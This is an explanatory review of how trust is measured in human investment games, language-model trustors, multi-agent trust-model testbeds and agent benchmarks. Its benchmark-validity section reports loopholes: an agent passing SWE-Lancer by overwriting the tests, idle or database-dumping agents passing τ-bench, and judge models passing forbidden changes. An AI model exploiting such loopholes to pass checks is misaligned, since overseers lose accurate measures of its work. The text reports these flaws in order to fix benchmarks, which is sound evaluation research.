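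The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Neither kind of game showed a simple correlation between risk attitudes and the amount sent, and the pattern appeared only after Houser and colleagues sorted the trustors into three types. Only six people in the last row were risk-seeking. Houser and colleagues also allow that risk attitudes may affect trust in a more complicated way. Fairley, Sanfey and colleagues suggest in *Trust and risk revisited* that the lottery questions are at fault, because giving up control to a person is a different kind of risk from a random draw. They propose measuring risk inside the trust game.

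### Asking people about trust

*Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) found that standard survey questions about trust, which are cheaper to run than these experiments, predicted how trustworthy people were in experiments much better than how trusting they were. Having trusted others in the past, outside the experiment, did predict trusting behaviour. The survey finding is disputed. Houser and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Fehr and colleagues in which survey answers correlated with the amount sent.

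Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, found, like Glaeser, that students who said they trusted strangers returned more money but did not send more. Their students were in Russia, South Africa and the United States. A narrower question, how much trustors expected to get back in this particular game, predicted the amount sent much better. Trustors who expected a share 10 percentage points larger sent about 10 units more out of 100, after adjustment for generosity, attitude to risk and background. Nobody paid trustors for accurate expectations, so some may have named one that justified what they sent.

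Even so, only 36% of the trustors who sent money expected a profit, and 38% expected a loss. Many of them evidently did not treat the game as an investment.

### Whether the motives add up

Cox's subtraction assumes that generosity contributes the same amount in both versions. Suppose that people send G + T in the ordinary game, where G comes from generosity and T from trust, and that they send G′ in the no-return version. The difference is

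(G + T) − G′ = T + (G − G′),

which equals T only if G and G′ are the same.

Ashraf and colleagues had each person play both versions, so their data can test whether the motives add up. If they do, a trustor who gave 10 units more than another in the no-return game should also send 10 units more in the ordinary game, provided that both expected the same return. The estimate was about 4 units, and 24 trustors sent less in the ordinary game than in the no-return game, which would make their trust negative. Random variation in single decisions and the upper limit of 100 units could each account for part of this, but such a large shortfall is hard to reconcile with strict addition.

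The computer versions that Houser and colleagues ran raise a similar doubt. Trustors sent 5.2 units on average when nobody else was involved and 5.0 when a passive person stood to gain. If generosity added to the wish to make money, trustors should have sent clearly more when another person stood to gain.

One likely reason is that the control changes more than the chance of a return. People may see a trustee who cannot send anything back as someone in need of a gift and one who can as a business partner, and apply different rules of fairness to each. A referee of Cox's paper raised this objection, which Cox left for later research. Another referee imagined a trustor who gives $5 when no return is possible but sends less in the ordinary game, because they would be angry if the trustee could share the money but kept it all. Cox replied that the subtraction then makes T too small, so finding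 any trust at all is more impressive. That answers the second referee well, but it does not help if the ordinary game makes people more generous, because T would then be too large.

For these reasons, a positive difference is better evidence that some trust is present than of how much there is. The evidence is stronger when several controls that change different things give the same result. The no-return version removes both the trustee's choice and the possibility of getting money back, while a computer that follows the same pattern of returns removes only the choice.

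When the same people play both versions, the first game can affect how they play the second. Trustors who played the no-return game first sent 37 units in the ordinary game, compared with 52 for those who played the ordinary game first. Researchers who test language models can avoid this by running each version in a new session, so that the model has no record of the other.

### Language models as trustors

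Xie and colleagues (2024) had language models play the trustor as 53 different characters, each with a name, gender and other personal details, and reported that the models generally showed trust. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 sent a median of 70% of its money in that study. That figure alone could reflect generosity rather than trust, so a claim about trust has to rest on comparisons with the study's other games, in which the partner could not return any money or chance decided the outcome.

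Ou and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. When given no character to play, each model sent about half of its points in a single round, much as people do. To control for misunderstanding, Ou and colleagues tested whether each model had grasped the rules and corrected its mistakes. They also told the models to play as selfish or unselfish people. ChatGPT-4 sent 23% of its points as a selfish player and 73% as an unselfish one, so an instruction about generosity moved its "trust" score by 50 percentage points.

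This makes a no-return control particularly important, because the half that ChatGPT-4 sent by default could be mostly generosity. Ou and colleagues used dictator-game results to identify selfish and unselfish people among their human participants, but the models did not play that game. There are two other reasons to doubt that the scores measure trust. In a six-round version, people sent about 14% more after their partner had returned 10% more, and none of the models consistently did anything similar without a character to play. The models also played both sides, with up to 30 games in a single request, so there was no separate partner to trust. The study supports the claim that these models sent amounts similar to those people send, but it does not establish why.

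Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, paired each model with a simple program that returned none, half or all of the tripled money, with the share fixed across ten rounds. Before each round, the model learned how much the program had returned on average so far. Li and colleagues also told the models to be helpful, to maximise profit or to seek risk.

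They report the winnings as a fraction of the most that a player could have earned, which is enough to work out roughly how much each model sent. A model that sends s dollars to a partner who returns a share r ends the round with 10 − s + 3rs. The average amounts sent per round were therefore about:

| Model and instruction | Partner returns nothing | Partner returns half | Partner returns everything |
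|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, maximise profit | $0.70 | $7.00 | $6.30 |
| o3-mini, maximise profit | $0 | $0 | $1.00 |
| o3-mini, seek risk | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, be helpful | $3.60 | $4.90 | $5.20 |

Li and colleagues follow common practice and measure trust by the amount sent. By that measure, the risk-seeking o3-mini showed the most trust possible, yet it sent everything to a partner that never returned any money. GPT-3.5-turbo also kept sending that partner money, about $3.60 a round, perhaps out of generosity or perhaps because it made little use of the information about past returns.

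The near-zero amounts in the second row are just as hard to interpret. Li and colleagues describe a collapse of trust in o1-mini and o3-mini when the models were told to maximise profit. But o1-mini described the ten-round game as "one-shot" in its written reasoning, so it may have misunderstood the task. Also, a model that sends nothing in the first round gets no information about how its partner would have behaved, so it has no more reason to send money in the second round than it had in the first, even if the partner would have returned everything.

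DeepSeek-R1 provides the best evidence of something like trust, because it sent about ten times as much to a partner that returned half as to one that returned nothing. Habit or unconditional generosity would not produce that difference. However, a model that was only learning which investment paid off would have behaved the same way. To rule this out, researchers could tell the model that a machine sets the returns and use the same three rates, as Houser and colleagues did in their computer versions. Without that comparison, the main experiment shows only that DeepSeek-R1 adjusted what it sent to what it got back, not that it trusted its partner.

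In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) measured beliefs instead of transfers in 20 models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several versions of Claude 3.5. They asked each model to imagine it was a researcher, showed it how much five trustees had received and returned, and asked it to predict the share the next trustee would return. They used the prediction to generate five new examples and asked again, for 30 rounds. Five examples are too few to outweigh the model's prior expectation, so the predictions drift towards that expectation over many rounds. Yan and colleagues repeated the procedure 270 times for each model, from nine starting points, and the predictions settled on a stable pattern.

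This method avoids confounds such as generosity and a taste for risk, because the model predicts what share people will return instead of sending money itself. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the shares that people return in experiments, which average 37%. Models such as GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted less, which Yan and colleagues interpret as less trust than people have. That does not follow, because the human figure is what trustees returned, not what trustors expected. A model could predict a lower share than people return and still be more optimistic than the average human trustor.

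The predictions also don't show what a model would do with its own money. The game triples whatever the trustor sends, so the trustor profits only if the trustee returns more than a third of the tripled amount. At the human average of 37%, each dollar sent brings back about $1.12. A model that acted on its prediction and cared only about average profit would send everything if it expected 37% and nothing if it expected 32%. If a model predicted 40% and still sent nothing, researchers could repeat the game with a lottery in place of the trustee that returned 40% on average. If the model then sent money, its earlier refusal would have something to do with the partner. If it still sent nothing, it might be avoiding risk in general, or failing to use its own prediction when it has to act.

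## Separating the trust model from the rest of the agent

An agent can expect a partner to return money and still send nothing, so researchers need to measure its expectations and its decisions separately. This is easier when the agent is an ordinary program, because separate pieces of code often form the expectations and make the decisions. The first piece, which computer scientists call a computational trust model, estimates how reliable other agents are from the agent's own experience of them and reports from third parties. The second, the decision mechanism, uses these estimates to choose a partner.

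The Beta Reputation System is a simple trust model. After r good outcomes and s bad ones with the same provider, its estimate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). A provider with no record gets 0.5, and one with eight good outcomes and two bad ones gets 0.75. The model also counts other agents' reports. It gives less weight to reports from agents that it rates as poor providers (Jelenc, Hermoso and colleagues, 2013, *Decision making matters*).

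Whether such an estimate counts as trust depends on the definition. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2016) calls Gambetta's definition the most widely accepted, and under that definition the estimate makes up most of trust. For Mayer and colleagues, it would be closer to a judgement of trustworthiness.

### Why earnings are an ambiguous score

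Many testbeds score a trust model by how much the agent using it earns. Suppose three providers, P, Q and R, do jobs worth 9, 6 and 1 tokens to whoever hires them, and two trust models have estimated these values. One decision rule always hires the provider with the highest estimate. Another hires at random, with probabilities proportional to the estimates, so that the agent keeps learning about all three.

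| | P | Q | R | Average earnings, hire the highest | Average earnings, hire in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 9 | 6 | 1 | | |
| Model 1's estimates | 7 | 6 | 3 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| Model 2's estimates | 6 | 7 | 0 | 6.0 | 7.4 |

Model 1 is more accurate than Model 2. Its average error is 1.3 tokens, compared with 1.7, and it ranks all three providers correctly, while Model 2 puts Q above P. The agent also earns more with Model 1 when it hires the highest-rated provider. But under the proportional rule it earns more with Model 2, because it never hires R, whereas with Model 1 it hires R for 3 jobs in 16. Even with perfect estimates, the agent would earn only 7.4 tokens under that rule, about the same as with Model 2. A testbed that reported only earnings could therefore rank either model first, depending on the hiring rule, which is not part of either model.

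### The art appraisers

Designers of trust models used to test them mostly in simulations they had written themselves, where their own model often came out best. The Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed was an attempt to provide a neutral test. *A specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed* (Fullam, Klos and colleagues, 2005) presents it as both a competition and a set of tools for controlled experiments.

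Agents in ART appraise paintings for clients, who pay $100 per appraisal. The paintings come from ten eras, and each agent knows some eras better than others. An agent can buy another agent's opinion of a painting for $10, or pay $1 for a report on how good a third agent's opinions are. The sellers may lie or do careless work. Agents that give more accurate appraisals get more clients in the next round, and the agent with the most money at the end wins.

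The 2006 winner was IAM, from the University of Southampton. *The ART of IAM*, by its designers Teacy, Huynh and colleagues, describes the agent's trust model and spending strategy separately. The trust model checked whether a seller's past errors were too large for an honest appraiser. It then estimated how much the remaining sellers' errors varied and gave more weight to opinions from those whose errors varied less.

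The strategy included a rule for how much IAM should spend on its own appraisals. In ART, the typical error of an appraisal, as a fraction of the painting's value, is

s + 0.5/C,

where s is lower for agents with more expertise and C is the number of dollars spent. For an agent with s = 0.2, the error is 0.70 after spending $1, 0.325 after $4 and 0.25 after $10. IAM always spent $4, because spending more would have improved the appraisal very little. This was a good business decision, but it had nothing to do with the reliability of other agents.

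IAM made 28% more profit than the runner-up, Neil. Teacy and colleagues credit both the cheap appraisals and the trust model. IAM received 10,601 opinions from Sabatini, the most accurate of the other finalists, and fewer than 450 from each of the rest, which is direct evidence that the trust model worked. But the records don't show how much of the 28% came from choosing sellers well. Neil came second while devoting less than 7% of its spending to opinions, and a finalist called Joey bought none.

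Billing also affected the winning margin and the ranking, even with every trust model unchanged. All five finalists sent more opinions than they were paid for. When Teacy and colleagues recalculated the profits as if buyers had paid for every opinion, IAM's lead shrank from 28% to 4%, and Joey rose from fifth place to third. The researchers do not say that the official scores were wrong, because some of the extra opinions may have been unsolicited.

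Carbo and Molina (2015), *Evolutionary-inspired approach to compare trust models in agent simulations*, reran the 2006 final with a different set of opponents, replacing the last-placed agent after each game with a copy of the winner. IAM won the first game, but Joey won all the others, until copies of Joey held all five places. IAM may have lost because Sabatini, which had supplied most of its accurate opinions, was the first agent replaced. If so, IAM's trust model may have been as good as before but had fewer accurate opinions to find.

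The ART final also gave researchers very little evidence of how well agents use reputation, even though reputation is in the testbed's name. Four of the five finalists spent nothing on reports about other agents, and the fifth, Neil, spent about 1% of its costs on them. Each game had only five agents, so each could learn about the others directly, and the rules did not define what a reputation value meant.

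According to Jelenc and colleagues, ART's creators observed that the most successful competitors had worked less on trust models than on how to invest their earnings. Zhang (2012), in *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors*, repeats Jøsang and Golbeck's criticism that ART was not flexible enough for realistic simulations or for testing how well many of the proposed models resist attack.

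### Later testbeds

ART's successors simplified the task but mostly kept the indirect score. TREET, by Kerr and Cohen, simulates a market in which sellers can take payment and never ship the goods. It compares the sales of honest and dishonest sellers, with buyers always choosing the seller they rate highest. In *DART*, Salehi-Abari and White propose a new criterion: how well a trust model resists adversaries who try to exploit it. Their agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and need, besides a trust model, policies for when to cooperate, whom to ask for opinions and whom to drop. Jelenc and colleagues object that a good result could come from the trust model, the policies or both.

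In P2P-Sim, which simulates a file-sharing network, malicious members use the trust model under test to find the least trustworthy sources, so that they can spread corrupt files. If the model is bad at recognising untrustworthy members, the attackers are less effective too, so changing the trust model also changes how hard the test is.

*A biologically inspired computational trust model for open multi-agent systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2024) included a useful control group of customers who chose a nearby provider at random. Other customers used one of two trust models, FIRE or CA. Each service was worth between −10 and +10 points to the customer, and half of the providers were harmful. In a stable population, customers using either model earned far more than those choosing at random, so both models were making use of differences between providers. FIRE did better for the first 38 interactions,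 and CA then stayed ahead until FIRE caught up near the end.

The random group serves a similar purpose to the no-return version of the investment game, because it shows what customers would earn without the trust model. However, it doesn't show why FIRE and CA perform differently. A FIRE customer rates the providers and picks one. A CA customer broadcasts a request for perfect service, then asks for lower quality if nobody takes the job, and each provider decides from its own record whether to accept. CA's advantage could come from better estimates, from asking for the best service first, or from letting providers decide. Lygizou and Kalles could narrow this down by adding a group that uses CA's request procedure but has providers accept at random.

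### Scoring the estimates directly

Jelenc and colleagues built the Alpha testbed to test a trust model without any decision mechanism. At each step the testbed, not the agent, picks a provider. It generates an outcome from that provider's true quality plus some noise, and gives the same outcome and the same third-party reports to every trust model. It then compares each model's ranking of the providers with the true ranking. Accuracy is the share of provider pairs that the model puts in the right order, with ties counting as half, so a model that gives every provider the same rating scores 0.5. Because it compares rankings, the testbed can also test models that use labels such as "good" and "very bad" instead of numbers.

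They also showed why the decision mechanism matters by running five trust models with each of the two rules from the example above. There were 100 providers, and the worse ones were more likely to lie about others. Each run had 500 steps, and the results are averages over 30 runs. Earnings are given as a fraction of what an agent would get by always choosing the best provider.

| Trust model | Accuracy, hire the highest | Earnings, hire the highest | Accuracy, hire in proportion | Earnings, hire in proportion |
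|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Singh and Sycara | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Abdul-Rahman and Hailes | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Beta Reputation System | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Travos | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| EigenTrust | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

EigenTrust earned the least under one rule and the most under the other. Only four of the ten pairs of models kept the same order of earnings when the rule changed. The Beta Reputation System and EigenTrust behaved like Models 1 and 2 in the example. The Beta Reputation System was more accurate under both rules, but its estimates cluster around 0.5, so proportional hiring barely favours the best providers. EigenTrust gives a score of zero to any provider with more bad outcomes than good, so it cannot rank those providers, but an agent using it almost never hires them.

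The decision rule also affects what a trust model can learn. An agent that always hires its current favourite learns little about the others, which is why the accuracy of the Beta Reputation System rose from 0.68 to 0.92 under the proportional rule. When agents choose their own partners, accuracy therefore depends on the decision rule as well as the trust model. Because the agents in this experiment chose their own partners, it is good evidence of the problem but does not test the proposed solution, which is to give every model the same experiences.

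Accuracy can also be misleading. With a stricter standard for what counts as a good outcome, Travos earned 0.96 under the hire-the-highest rule, more than any other model, although its accuracy was only 0.54. It could distinguish the best providers but confused the rest, which doesn't reduce earnings if the agent never hires them. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to measure the ability to judge every provider or only the ability to find the best one. To measure only the ability to find the best provider, they should score only the top of the ranking.

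### Swapping and crossing components

These cases suggest a general procedure:

1. Give every trust model the same recorded experiences and reports.
2. Score its estimates against the providers' true reliability, which the testbed knows.
3. Run every trust model with every decision rule, and keep everything else the same.
4. Compare the effect of changing the trust model under each rule.

In the example, replacing Model 2 with Model 1 adds 3 tokens under the hire-the-highest rule and subtracts 1 under the proportional rule. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one component depends on another. Researchers should report the two effects separately, because their average, a gain of 1 token, is not the effect under either rule.

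It also helps to test a trust model with perfect information and one that gives every provider the same rating. In the example, an agent that uses the hire-the-highest rule and breaks ties at random would earn 9 tokens with the first model and 5.3 with the second, so better estimates could add at most 3.7 tokens. If this gap were close to zero, earnings would be almost useless for comparing trust models.

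The same approach would work for IAM. At the start of a game, IAM treats all other agents' opinions as equally reliable. Researchers could stop it from updating its estimates of reliability but leave its $4 rule and the rest of its strategy unchanged. The fall in profit would show how much the trust model contributed, at least with that strategy and against those opponents.

A drawback of fixed experiences is that the agent can't look for information. If the definition of trust includes giving strangers a first chance, the decision rule is part of what researchers want to measure. Jelenc and colleagues accept testing a trust model and a decision mechanism together when their designers propose them as a unit. A good decision may also depend on more than a provider's reliability. Yu points out that most research on trust models assumes that a provider can handle unlimited requests. If capacity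 is limited and many agents correctly identify the best provider and all hire it, the provider may become overloaded and do worse work.

### Agents without a separate trust model

Most language-model agents have no separate trust model that researchers could replace. The same neural network reads the history and chooses the action, and if it also estimates how reliable a partner is, nobody knows where to find that estimate. Some agents are designed to keep written notes about their partners, which researchers can swap or edit. For other agents, the obvious substitute is to ask them for their estimates.

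Researchers can give the agent a fixed history, ask how reliable each provider is, and score the answers as they would score any trust model's output. They should ask in a separate copy of the session, because answering the question could change what the agent does next. Suppose the agent gives the same estimates as Model 1 but divides its jobs equally among P, Q and R. It then earns 5.3 tokens per job, although it would earn 9 by applying the hire-the-highest rule to its estimates. Its low earnings therefore do not come from an inability to tell the providers apart. It might be trying out all three to learn more about them, so the researchers should also check whom it hires when it knows the job is the last one.

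Researchers can also supply the estimates themselves, as ratings in the agent's instructions. If the agent hires P once it has accurate ratings, it can use such information when given it. If it switches to R when the researchers reverse the ratings but leave the history unchanged, the ratings are affecting its choice.

However, none of this shows that the agent uses an estimate when nobody asks for one. It may work out the numbers only when asked, and people's stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. Researchers could change the history so that P fails its last five jobs, and check whether the agent's stated estimate and its hiring both change. If only the estimate changes, the agent is probably not acting on it. If both change, the agent may be using the estimate to choose, or the failures may be affecting its estimate and its hiring separately.

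## Testing whether a high score needs the capability

Reversing the ratings in an agent's instructions, as in the hiring example, shows whether that agent uses the ratings. Researchers can also test the task itself by removing something the capability requires and measuring how much the score drops. If an agent that cannot see its partners' records earns about as much as one that can, high earnings are not evidence that an agent can tell reliable partners from unreliable ones.

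In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) define task validity as the requirement that an agent be able to solve a task if and only if it has the capability the task targets. Removing that capability from an agent and checking whether it can still solve the task tests the "only if" part.

### How much of the score survives

Suppose every partner in a delegation task either always delivers or never does. An agent gains 5 tokens when it delegates to a partner that delivers, loses 5 when it delegates to one that doesn't, and gets nothing if it doesn't delegate. If 90% of partners deliver, an agent that recognises which partners deliver earns 4.5 tokens per meeting on average. An agent with no access to the records can delegate every time and earn 4.0.

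It would be misleading to say that 4.0/4.5, or 89%, of the score survives, because an agent that decides by tossing a coin already earns 2.0. Let N be the score of a normal agent, D the score of the deprived agent and R the score of a random one. The share of the improvement over chance that survives is

(D − R)/(N − R) = (4.0 − 2.0)/(4.5 − 2.0) = 0.8.

With this mix of partners, an agent can get most of the skilled agent's gain over chance without recognising partners. If only half of the partners deliver, the skilled agent earns 2.5, while the deprived agent and the coin-tosser both earn 0, so the share of the gain available without recognising partners falls to 0. The designers can therefore make the score depend much more on the capability by changing the mix of partners and keeping the rules the same.

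The deprived agent should be as good as possible without the capability. In the 90% version, an agent that never delegates earns 0, which gives a share of −0.8 and makes the task look far more demanding than it is. When N is close to R, small random differences in the scores also produce large changes in the share.

### Random and do-nothing agents

The easiest tests to run use agents that act at random or do nothing, since these need no training and no language model. In the audit mentioned earlier, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, while an agent running on GPT-4o passed 35%.

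Some customers in τ-bench's airline tasks ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Because τ-bench compares the final database with the correct one, an agent can also pass these tasks without reading the request or changing anything.

The fault is in the scoring, although Zhu and colleagues count this as a failure of task validity. Refusing a forbidden request is reasonable to test, since the agent has to look up the booking, apply the rules and turn down a customer who may insist. Zhu and colleagues also mark the scoring down in their own checklist, because the correct final state is too easy to reach.

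This fault makes ordinary scores hard to interpret. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% of 50 airline tasks, while GPT-5 passed 30% and DeepSeek R1 10%. If 19 of the 50 tasks required no change, as the 38% figure implies, Claude's 27 passes could include all 19 and only 8 of the other 31, or none of the 19 and 27 of the other 31. Its success rate on tasks that required a change could be anywhere from 26% to 87%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 scored below the do-nothing agent, so they must have failed some tasks that they would have passed by doing nothing. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately would remove most of this ambiguity.

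*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar check, in which researchers fed recorded and altered runs to τ-bench's official scoring program. When they corrupted one database change in a successful run, its score fell from 1 to 0, so the program does catch wrong actions. An empty run still passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%, close to the 6% that Zhu and colleagues found.

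These figures apply to the original τ-bench. Version 1.0.0 of its successor, τ²-bench, was released in March 2026 and still passes or fails airline tasks based on the final database and any required outputs, according to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026). *Agent Self-Improvement with Frozen Weights* (2026) reports that scores from version 2.0.0, released in October 2026, are not comparable with those from the 1.x versions. Researchers should therefore rerun the do-nothing agent on whichever version they use.

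Having a language model judge the transcript is not an easy fix. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* examined 11 τ²-bench episodes in which human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change. One judge model passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it could read. A stronger judge passed 6. When the stronger judge also had the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the episodes in which the agent had acted correctly.

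A simpler remedy is to pair each forbidden request with an almost identical one that the policy allows, and give credit only to agents that handle both correctly. An idle agent would then score zero. The same problem could arise in a test of trust that contained only unreliable partners, since an agent that never delegated would get full marks.

Other trivial agents expose other faults. Zhu and colleagues found that for 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the grader checks for a piece of database text anywhere in the agent's answer, so an agent that prints the whole database passes. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the tests. Trivial agents cost little to run, yet at least seven of the ten benchmarks in the audit came without results for them.

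### Agents that cannot see: the StarCraft case

A random agent can fail a task that requires little of the capability. A more demanding test is to train agents to do as well as they can without the information that the capability uses. The best-known example concerns the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a testbed of 14 small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one soldier or vehicle and sees only what is near it, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Researchers used SMAC to measure how well a team coordinates when each member has only part of the information, and by 2022 the best methods won nearly every battle.

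In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) asked whether agents needed to observe the battle to win. They tested open-loop policies, which are fixed plans that ignore what happens during the battle. An agent following one knows which team member it is and how many time steps have passed, but not where the enemies are or whether its teammates are alive.

In a deterministic world, where nothing happens by chance, some open-loop policy is always optimal. Suppose that every battle starts in the same state s₀, and that the state and the team's actions completely determine the next state:

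sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

Suppose a normal team plays as well as possible, and we record its actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. A second team that plays back this list also starts in s₀ and takes the same first action, so it reaches the same s₁, where the next action on the list is again the right one. The same holds at every later step, so the second team passes through every state the first one did and gets the same result without observing any state. If the first team's policy involves some randomness, at least one of the lists it could produce does at least as well as the policy's average.

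This also removes much of the need to share information. Partial information makes coordination harder only if one agent sees something that another needs and cannot work out for itself. If the whole battle is predictable, every agent can learn its part beforehand.

To test whether SMAC was predictable enough for this, Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop and normal versions of agents with two standard learning methods, MAPPO and QMIX. In both versions, the training algorithm could use the full state of the battle, as is usual in SMAC, but the open-loop agents themselves could not. The researchers trained the QMIX version only on maps that open-loop MAPPO agents had not completely solved.

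Most map names give the units on each side, so 5m_vs_6m sets five marines against six. The main results were:

| Performance of open-loop agents | Maps |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable from normal agents with MAPPO | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| Well below normal agents, but with high win rates | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| Good with QMIX | 2c_vs_64zg, MMM2 |
| No good policy with either method | 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z, 5m_vs_6m |

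Open-loop agents did worse than normal ones overall, so observations were useful. But on the four maps in the first row, a high win rate is not evidence that agents can respond to the enemy or to one another, because open-loop agents, which can do neither, won just as often. An average over all 14 maps mixes these four with maps where observations seem to matter.

The open-loop agents still had some information about the battle. SMAC gives every agent a list of the actions it can currently take, which includes attacking a particular enemy only when that enemy is in range, and Ellis and colleagues left this list available to the open-loop agents. An agent could therefore learn to strongly favour attacking and rely on the list to rule out impossible attacks, which is a simple way of reacting to the battle. Some of the success that seems to come from a memorised plan may have come from this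 instead. A cleaner test would let agents choose any action and have impossible ones do nothing.

### Masking some of the information

Researchers can also hide one kind of information at a time to find out which kinds matter. Ellis and colleagues did this with Q-values, the estimates QMIX agents learn of how much reward the team will collect from a given point onwards. They recorded thousands of battles fought by trained agents, set chosen features of the recordings to zero, and trained a new network to predict the original Q-values from what remained. If the predictions stay accurate without a feature, the Q-values depend little on it.

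The win rates of the open-loop agents are better evidence of what each map requires than the errors in predicting Q-values. With every feature hidden, the typical error was about 12% of the average Q-value or less on every tested map except 5m_vs_6m, where it was 21%. Ellis and colleagues take the low errors as further evidence that the agents can do without observations. This is doubtful because no open-loop agent learned to win on corridor, even though the error there was only 7.8%, compared with 3.7% when nothing was hidden. If all the available actions have Q-values between 6.9 and 7.1, a prediction of 7.0 is accurate to within 2% but does not help an agent choose among them.

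The masks are more useful for comparing features. On 2c_vs_64zg, where two large units face 64 small ones, hiding the enemies' health raised the error from 1.8% to 5.5%, while hiding everything about the teammate raised it only to 1.9%. The agents' estimates depended on information about the enemy and hardly at all on information about the teammate, which suggests that this map is a poor test of coordination.

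### Repairing the task and repeating the test

Ellis and colleagues then built SMACv2, in which agents cannot know the situation in advance. It draws each team's units at random and varies their starting positions, sometimes placing the agents in the centre with enemies on all sides. Sight and attack ranges also differ between unit types, whereas in SMAC they were the same for all units.

They repeated both tests to check that the changes had worked. An open-loop version of MAPPO failed to learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map, including those where normal MAPPO and QMIX agents won often. If the normal agents had failed too, the maps might just have been too hard. In the masking test, hiding everything now increased the error by at least 12% of the average Q-value, compared with at most 7% on the original maps. Hiding information about teammates also increased the error substantially.

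This is strong evidence that SMACv2 requires agents to observe the battle, but an agent that looks around and attacks the weakest enemy in range may still be ignoring its team. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder version, in which only the first agent to spot an enemy can see it for the rest of the battle. When all six agents could see enemies normally, they came close to beating five opponents in some cases. Under the restriction, the same methods struggled to reach even modest win rates. The lost information was valuable to the agents, but such low win rates cannot show that any team had learned to pass it on.

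### Removing the messages between agents

With language models, deprivation often requires no training, because researchers can simply leave information out of the text the model receives. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BattleAgentBench*, had language models drive tanks in teams, scoring points for hitting enemy tanks and bases. They ran the three hardest stages with and without a channel for sending messages to other agents. These results also include a random agent, so they are enough to compute the surviving share:

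| Model | With messages (N) | Without messages (D) | Random (R) | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.2 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 4.33 |

Without messages, Claude kept about two thirds of its advantage over random play, and GPT-4o mini kept nearly all of its advantage. GLM-4-Flash did much better without messages, as did most of the 11 models tested. GLM-4-Flash's share of 4.33 is not meaningful in itself, because its score with messages was so close to the random score.

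Wang and colleagues conclude that only Claude and GPT-4o mini cooperated effectively. The conclusion about GPT-4o mini rests on a difference of 0.3 points, with three runs per stage. The weaker models may also have improved because the task became simpler, since several made fewer formatting errors once they no longer had to write messages. Agents without messages can still cooperate by watching their teammates, so the test measures how much of the score required messages rather than cooperation in general.

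### One agent doing the whole team's work

The most resource-intensive test replaces a team with a single agent that does all the work. If the single agent scores as well as the team, the team's score is not evidence that its members coordinated, because the task doesn't require coordination between agents.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *MAC-Bench* that many tasks used to evaluate teams of language models are unlikely to pass this test. They sampled 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks and checked whether the work divided into substantial parts that depended on each other. In GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), 98% of the sampled tasks were a single piece of work or mainly a series of steps. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), the figure was 74%, and only 22% had parts that clearly depended on each other. A team may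 still do better than a single agent on such tasks, perhaps because a second agent catches mistakes, but a high score is weak evidence that the agents combined separate pieces of work well.

MAC-Bench is an attempt to supply better tasks. Each of its 48 tasks has 3 to 10 substantial parts that must agree with one another. One involves allocating flats to 48 households, where changing a household's flat can affect its fees, key-collection appointment and assigned officer. Chen and colleagues also checked the scoring more thoroughly than most. The scoring program accepted a reference solution for every task and rejected every untouched starting state. It also rejected all 36 deliberately faulty results they made for 12 of the tasks.

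They compared a single agent with four multi-agent systems, using the same language model in each comparison. The progress score is the average share of a task's goals that a system achieved.

| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, progress score | 17.74% | 21.88% |
| Best team (Meta-Team), progress score | 22.63% | 23.88% |
| Single agent, tasks fully solved | 2 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
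| Best team, tasks fully solved | 3 of 48 | 2 of 48 |

With both models, the single agent made more progress than the other three teams. Assuming that an idle agent makes no progress, the single agent reached 78% of Meta-Team's score with GPT-6 Luna and 92% with DeepSeek-Flash. So an agent with no teammates could make most of the progress that the best team made.

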